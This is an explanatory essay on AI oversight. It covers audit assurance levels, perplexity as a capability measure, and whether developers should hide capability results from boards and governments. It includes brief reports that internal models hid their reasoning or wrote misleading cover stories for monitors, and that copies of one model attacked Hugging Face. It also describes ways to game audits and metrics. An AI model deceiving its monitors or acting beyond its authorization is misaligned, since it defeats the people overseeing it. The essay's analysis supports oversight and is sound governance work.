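No law enforces the accord, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord refers vaguely to possible future laws and that Dario Amodei called it only "a start". A company that quietly dropped the accord would break only a promise, though a listed company that falsely told investors it was complying could still face a fraud claim.

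Some of the dates that the companies agreed to in early December are firmer than others. They promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company only "will aim to have" its board committee meet by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

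### How deep does an audit go?

A sponsor that hears "an independent auditor found no problems" needs to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, running several versions of a model and reading selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
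| 2 | Months, with samples of test logs, computing records and staff interviews | Careless testing and cherry-picked results | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment and any major undisclosed training run | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
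| 4 | Continuous, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Only the first level was achievable when Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026. They expected the second to be possible by mid-2026, and the third and fourth perhaps during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

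A clean audit is stronger evidence at higher levels. At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, so their approval is very weak evidence that it has concealed nothing. At the second, they rerun some of the company's tests, which would expose a company that reported only its most reassuring results, but they could still miss a model that it had left out of its records. A sponsor that suspects deliberate concealment needs at least the third level, which nobody has yet shown to be practical.

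The METR and Redwood investigation doesn't fit neatly into any level. The investigators read internal transcripts and questioned staff, as second-level auditors would, but they had only six days and couldn't run the main model, which even first-level auditors can normally do. The accord is short and its requirements are deliberately light, so a company could probably satisfy it with an audit at any level.

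Companies are more likely to worry about leaks of their methods than about the cost of auditing, which at several million dollars a year is trivial to a company like Anthropic. The shortage of skilled auditors is also a bigger obstacle than cost.

An audit can be less reliable, however, when the developer chooses and pays the auditor, because the developer can look for a friendlier one the next year. Brundage and colleagues want rules against this, and at the third level they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. US law already partly addresses the problem in financial audits of listed companies by making a board committee, rather than management, responsible for appointing and paying the auditor. Boards could do the same for safety auditors, and insist on reading their full findings when the public gets only a summary.

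### Could one number replace all this?

Sponsors could compare developers' claims more easily if every company reported the same simple measurement. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two men suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

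Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose the model gave the words of a four-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. A model that always spread its probability equally over four words, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity.

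With this measure, a tester doesn't have to choose tools, write clever instructions or decide how many attempts to allow, so a developer can't lower the result by putting little effort into elicitation. Two laboratories can also compare their figures directly if they use the same passages and count words in the same way.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A model can become much better at hacking this way without becoming better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory close to an agreed limit could therefore keep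 making its model more dangerous while the model's perplexity stayed the same.

A developer could also deliberately worsen a model's perplexity score. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 every time, for a perplexity of 2. Before the test, the developer adjusts the output so that the correct word gets only 1/4 but still ranks first. The perplexity rises to 4, so the model looks weaker, yet a user who always takes its top choice gets the same text. An evaluator with access to the original model could detect this change. To detect gains from reinforcement learning, the evaluator would have to test the model on real tasks, and the score would again depend on elicitation.

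## Does holding back capability results protect oversight or undermine it?

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting a uranium atom released more neutrons than it took. He realised that this could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, credit him with triggering Britain's bomb project, though Frisch and Peierls supplied the essential theory in 1940.

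Rotblat had good reasons for staying silent and for later speaking. A developer may also have good reasons to hide a result from its sponsor, but doing so makes the sponsor less able to supervise the work.

### The case for silence

A sponsor might do harm with what it learns. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener feared this after Hiroshima. In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, Wiener (1947) argued that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He wrote that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they were "least inclined to trust" with it.

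A sponsor's aims can also change after the work has begun. Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Scientists who had already reported their results to Groves could not take them back.

A laboratory that reveals a large lead may also make its competitors less careful, if companies react like the players in a recent experiment. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to what the opponent does. The race was short and stylised, and the researchers had not planned the analyses behind these findings in advance.

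Finally, the result may be wrong. Suppose 2% of new models can take over a company's network, and a test catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 20 that have the ability and 49 that don't, so a positive result is right only 29% of the time. If a second, equally accurate and independent test is also positive, the chance that the model has the ability rises to 89%. A board that cancelled a project after one positive result would usually be making a mistake, and might not be able to reassemble the team.

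Doubt about a result is a good reason to repeat the test quickly but a weak one for hiding the result, because the developer can report both. Anthropic did something similar in its August 2026 risk report. According to Axios, it wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

### What the sponsor loses

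A sponsor still has to make decisions when it hasn't heard about a result. If a laboratory's managers hide a hacking result because they think the board would overreact, they are in effect making the board's decision for it. The board will still vote on the release, but with a false idea of what it is releasing.

Management also usually has a stake in the answer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and that some felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The employees may be wrong about their executives, but a sponsor can't check a judgement if it doesn't know that anyone has made one.

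If the sponsor later finds out, it will also have less reason to believe honest reports, so the developer will struggle to reassure it even when a model is harmless. Suppose the sponsor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can take over a network, and expects the developer to admit this 95% of the time. If the developer reports that the model can't do it, the sponsor can lower its estimate to about 1%. If the sponsor learns that the developer hides half of such results, the same report lowers the estimate only to about 11%.

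A model can still be stolen while its developer conceals its capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American model. A sponsor that doesn't know about such a model can't ask how well the developer protects it or prepare for its theft.

Staff could misuse the model, or it could cause harm on its own, as OpenAI's internal research model did when copies of it attacked Hugging Face. Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The developer may therefore know less about its own model than it thinks, and secrecy leaves fewer people who might notice.

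### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Kokotajlo made a much broader case against secrecy in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that the leaders of the first company to build it would keep it secret for months, for fear of a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, the company would use it to automate research and create still stronger systems.

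In this scenario, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought hurried development would produce at least a few faults that could lead the system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. He concluded that the most likely outcome was a superhuman system that acted against its developers' intentions while they believed it was safe. If the system did work as intended, the same small group would hold unprecedented power.

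In his scenario, the company tells the White House about AGI and persuades the President to protect the secret from China. The President would then probably see a whistleblower as a traitor, whereas a President who had been kept in the dark might be alarmed into shutting the company down. A sponsor can therefore be well informed and still be a poor overseer, because it has come to share the developer's interest in secrecy.

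Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to expect that rivals would go almost as fast as they could anyway, and that China would find out through spying. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly because they feared losing its funding, but Stalin still found out about it.

He proposed that, above a certain capability level, companies publish their best internal test scores and their argument for why the public is safe, but not the models themselves. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and let their own staff criticise the safety argument in public.

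### The best replies

In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader objected that these measures would reveal a lot to competitors by pointing them towards the right research and helping them raise money. Another replied that the main issue was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind, and how that compared with the benefits of informing more people.

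Nobody knows whether a company would use a longer lead to work on safety or to build the next model sooner. Kokotajlo's claim that disclosure would hardly speed up the race is the weakest part of his argument, because it relies on his guess that rivals are already working almost as hard as they can. His point about how few people would be checking the system doesn't depend on that guess.

Another commenter objected that telling the President would just concentrate power in the President's hands. The commenter thought asking the public would not solve this, because there is no reliable way to combine so many people's preferences. A third hoped that a laboratory close to winning would withhold its system from the executive branch for the last week or two and make some of the final decisions itself.

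This applies Wiener's fear of the sponsor to AI. But Wiener only withheld his own work from others, while this laboratory, to protect the public from unaccountable power, would itself exercise unaccountable control over the most powerful technology in the world.

Some readers doubted that secrecy was possible, since outsiders could guess what a laboratory a few months ahead had achieved. But a guess gives a sponsor little to act on. Another commenter noted that even if people in the industry know roughly what is happening, everyone else can dismiss it as hype if there is no credible source.

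*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a METR employee, discusses complete openness. This would make it much harder for a company to train hidden loyalties into models that governments and armies rely on. But it would also destroy most of the value of companies' trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system of third-party audits instead. That would suit most sponsors, because a board deciding on a release needs to know what the model can do but rarely needs the details of how it was trained.

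### Does secrecy calm a race?

Two economic models suggest that hiding capabilities from rivals can make a race worse. In the first, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when the risk is low and hold back to let safety research catch up when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

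Firms can restrain themselves partly because each can see when the other speeds up, and can respond. Suppose safety research moves at half of the firms' top speed, and both firms have slowed down to match it. A firm that secretly returns to full speed gains half a month's progress every month. It builds a lead of half a month if its rival can see new capabilities after one month, and three months if they stay hidden for six. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, so restraint is harder to sustain.

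The second model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), complicates this because a little more transparency is not always an improvement. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops, and if the rival does stop, the firm learns of it only after a delay. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping early becomes stable again only once detection is faster still.

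Both models include only two firms, with no board or government. They concern what rivals know, but a developer can brief its board without telling a competitor. The danger of a race is therefore a reason to share the result with fewer people, over a secure channel. It justifies hiding the result from the sponsor only if the sponsor is likely to leak it or start its own crash programme in response.

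### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with no selfish motive will suppress too many results if each of them can do it alone. Suppose a hacking result that the board should see has to pass through five people: the tester, a team leader, the head of safety, a lawyer and the executive who writes the board papers. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly withholding it, the chance that all five pass it on is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the board doesn't see the result 41% of the time.

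Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If any one of N people can act alone, and each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

"The Unilateralist's Curse" mostly discusses people who might go ahead with something harmful, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus, but it notes that the same mathematics applies when anyone can spoil something good. A laboratory can therefore change the risk by changing who can act alone. The table assumes that each of the five people would go ahead with something harmful 10% of the time and spoil something good 10% of the time.

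| Rule | A result the board should see stays hidden | A result that should stay secret gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can block it | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one person can send it | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. An unnecessary report wastes an hour of the board's time, while a missing one could lead the board to release a dangerous model, so any tester should be able to report to the board. Letting any one person block the decision makes more sense when the question is whether to publish instructions for making a virus.

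These figures also assume that people make mistakes independently. If all five always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 10% under every rule. Mistakes by colleagues who share an employer, information and a stake in the company's value are probably partly correlated, so a majority vote among them is less reliable than the table suggests.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position discuss the decision, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. Someone who can't consult the others should assume they disagree and consider why. In one of their examples with four people, each should go ahead only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. By the same rule, someone tempted to suppress a result should do so only if the harm from reporting it looks at least that large.

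They also consider whether a vote should include everyone the decision affects, not only those able to act. The board would then get a vote on whether it should be told the result, but it couldn't cast that vote without learning the result. Telling one independent director first would partly solve this problem.

The obvious objection is that history owes a lot to people who defied their colleagues. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede their principle might not have improved history overall if people had followed it. They reply that unilateral acts which turned out well may be easier to remember. In any case, Ellsberg disclosed what others were hiding, so his example supports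 a tester who tells the board what an executive is withholding much more than it supports the executive.

### Open ways to object

A developer that distrusts its sponsor can refuse the work openly. A scientist at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of one of his wartime papers, to use in a guided missile project. In his letter, Wiener refused but told the scientist that the government owned the paper and might supply it. He admitted that this made his protest "pro forma". He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

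Wiener hid nothing from the government that had paid for the paper, and both the company and anyone thinking of funding his next project knew that he objected. But an open refusal may only send the client elsewhere. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) draws this lesson from OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, announced hours after the Pentagon had turned against Anthropic.

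By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to resign from Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Allies were designing theirs. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief first produced a dossier accusing him of spying, then conceded that it was worthless but insisted he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

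The project's managers knew his real reason for leaving, but he did not tell his colleagues, many of whom had also joined because of Germany. Those who told him why they stayed mostly wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. If he had been free to explain his departure, some of them might have reconsidered. AI employees have had more freedom to speak. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* described several who had quit in protest or gone public with their concerns.

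Scientists can also agree to stop work without deceiving the people who fund it, as a large group of American microbiologists did in mid-1974. They paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle how to do it safely. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

If the sponsor is the problem, staff can tell a different overseer, such as a regulator or a legislative committee. This works only if that overseer is independent of the sponsor. In Kokotajlo's scenario, for example, a company employee who went to a federal agency would still be reporting to a President who wanted the secret kept.

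For most AI results, the best alternative is to report the capability without the method. In April 2026, Anthropic told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the code to exploit them, but it withheld the model from general release. That August, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A board or government can act on such statements without knowing how the company trained the model.

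If the developer reports the capability, rivals still learn that it is achievable, which may be the most valuable information they get. The developer can reduce that risk by telling only the sponsor. A sponsor that doubts the claim can ask for a private demonstration.

### When could silence serve oversight?

With so many open alternatives, silence towards a legitimate sponsor is rarely necessary. It could still help if the sponsor's own office was leaking, for example, or if one official was likely to misuse the result. It would then have to meet all of these conditions:

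1. **Another legitimate body has the full result and can overrule the developer.** Heisenberg had no such body to turn to in Nazi Germany, so if he did mislead Speer, he was resisting his government, not helping anyone oversee it.
2. **The silence ends on a fixed date, before the sponsor makes a decision that depends on the result.** EcoHealth's fifth-year report arrived nearly two years late, with no agreed date for the delay to end.
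3. **The developer says nothing false in the meantime.** Texas Gulf Sulphur had a legitimate reason to keep its ore discovery quiet while it bought land, but not to issue a press release that played the discovery down.
4. **The person who chooses silence does not benefit from it.** Livermore's director preferred not to send Woodruff's corrections, although his laboratory had gained money from optimistic reports about the laser.
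5. **The developer keeps the capability secure and restricts its use.** OpenAI's internal research model would have failed this condition in July 2026, when its copies attacked Hugging Face.
6. **Somebody writes down the result and the reasons for withholding it at the time.** Only anonymous recollections explain why OpenAI shelved its "Five Levels" paper, so outsiders can't tell whether its contract with Microsoft was the real reason.

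A case that met all six might look like this. A tester finds that a model can break into networks, and also has evidence that one director is leaking board papers to a competitor. The tester gives the full result to the independent chair of the board's safety committee, who can block the release, and the two of them record why they are not yet telling the other directors. They restrict access to the model and set a two-week deadline, well before the release vote, for giving the result to the rest of the board. If the board moves the vote up, the chair must tell the other directors sooner, even if no one has dealt with the leak.
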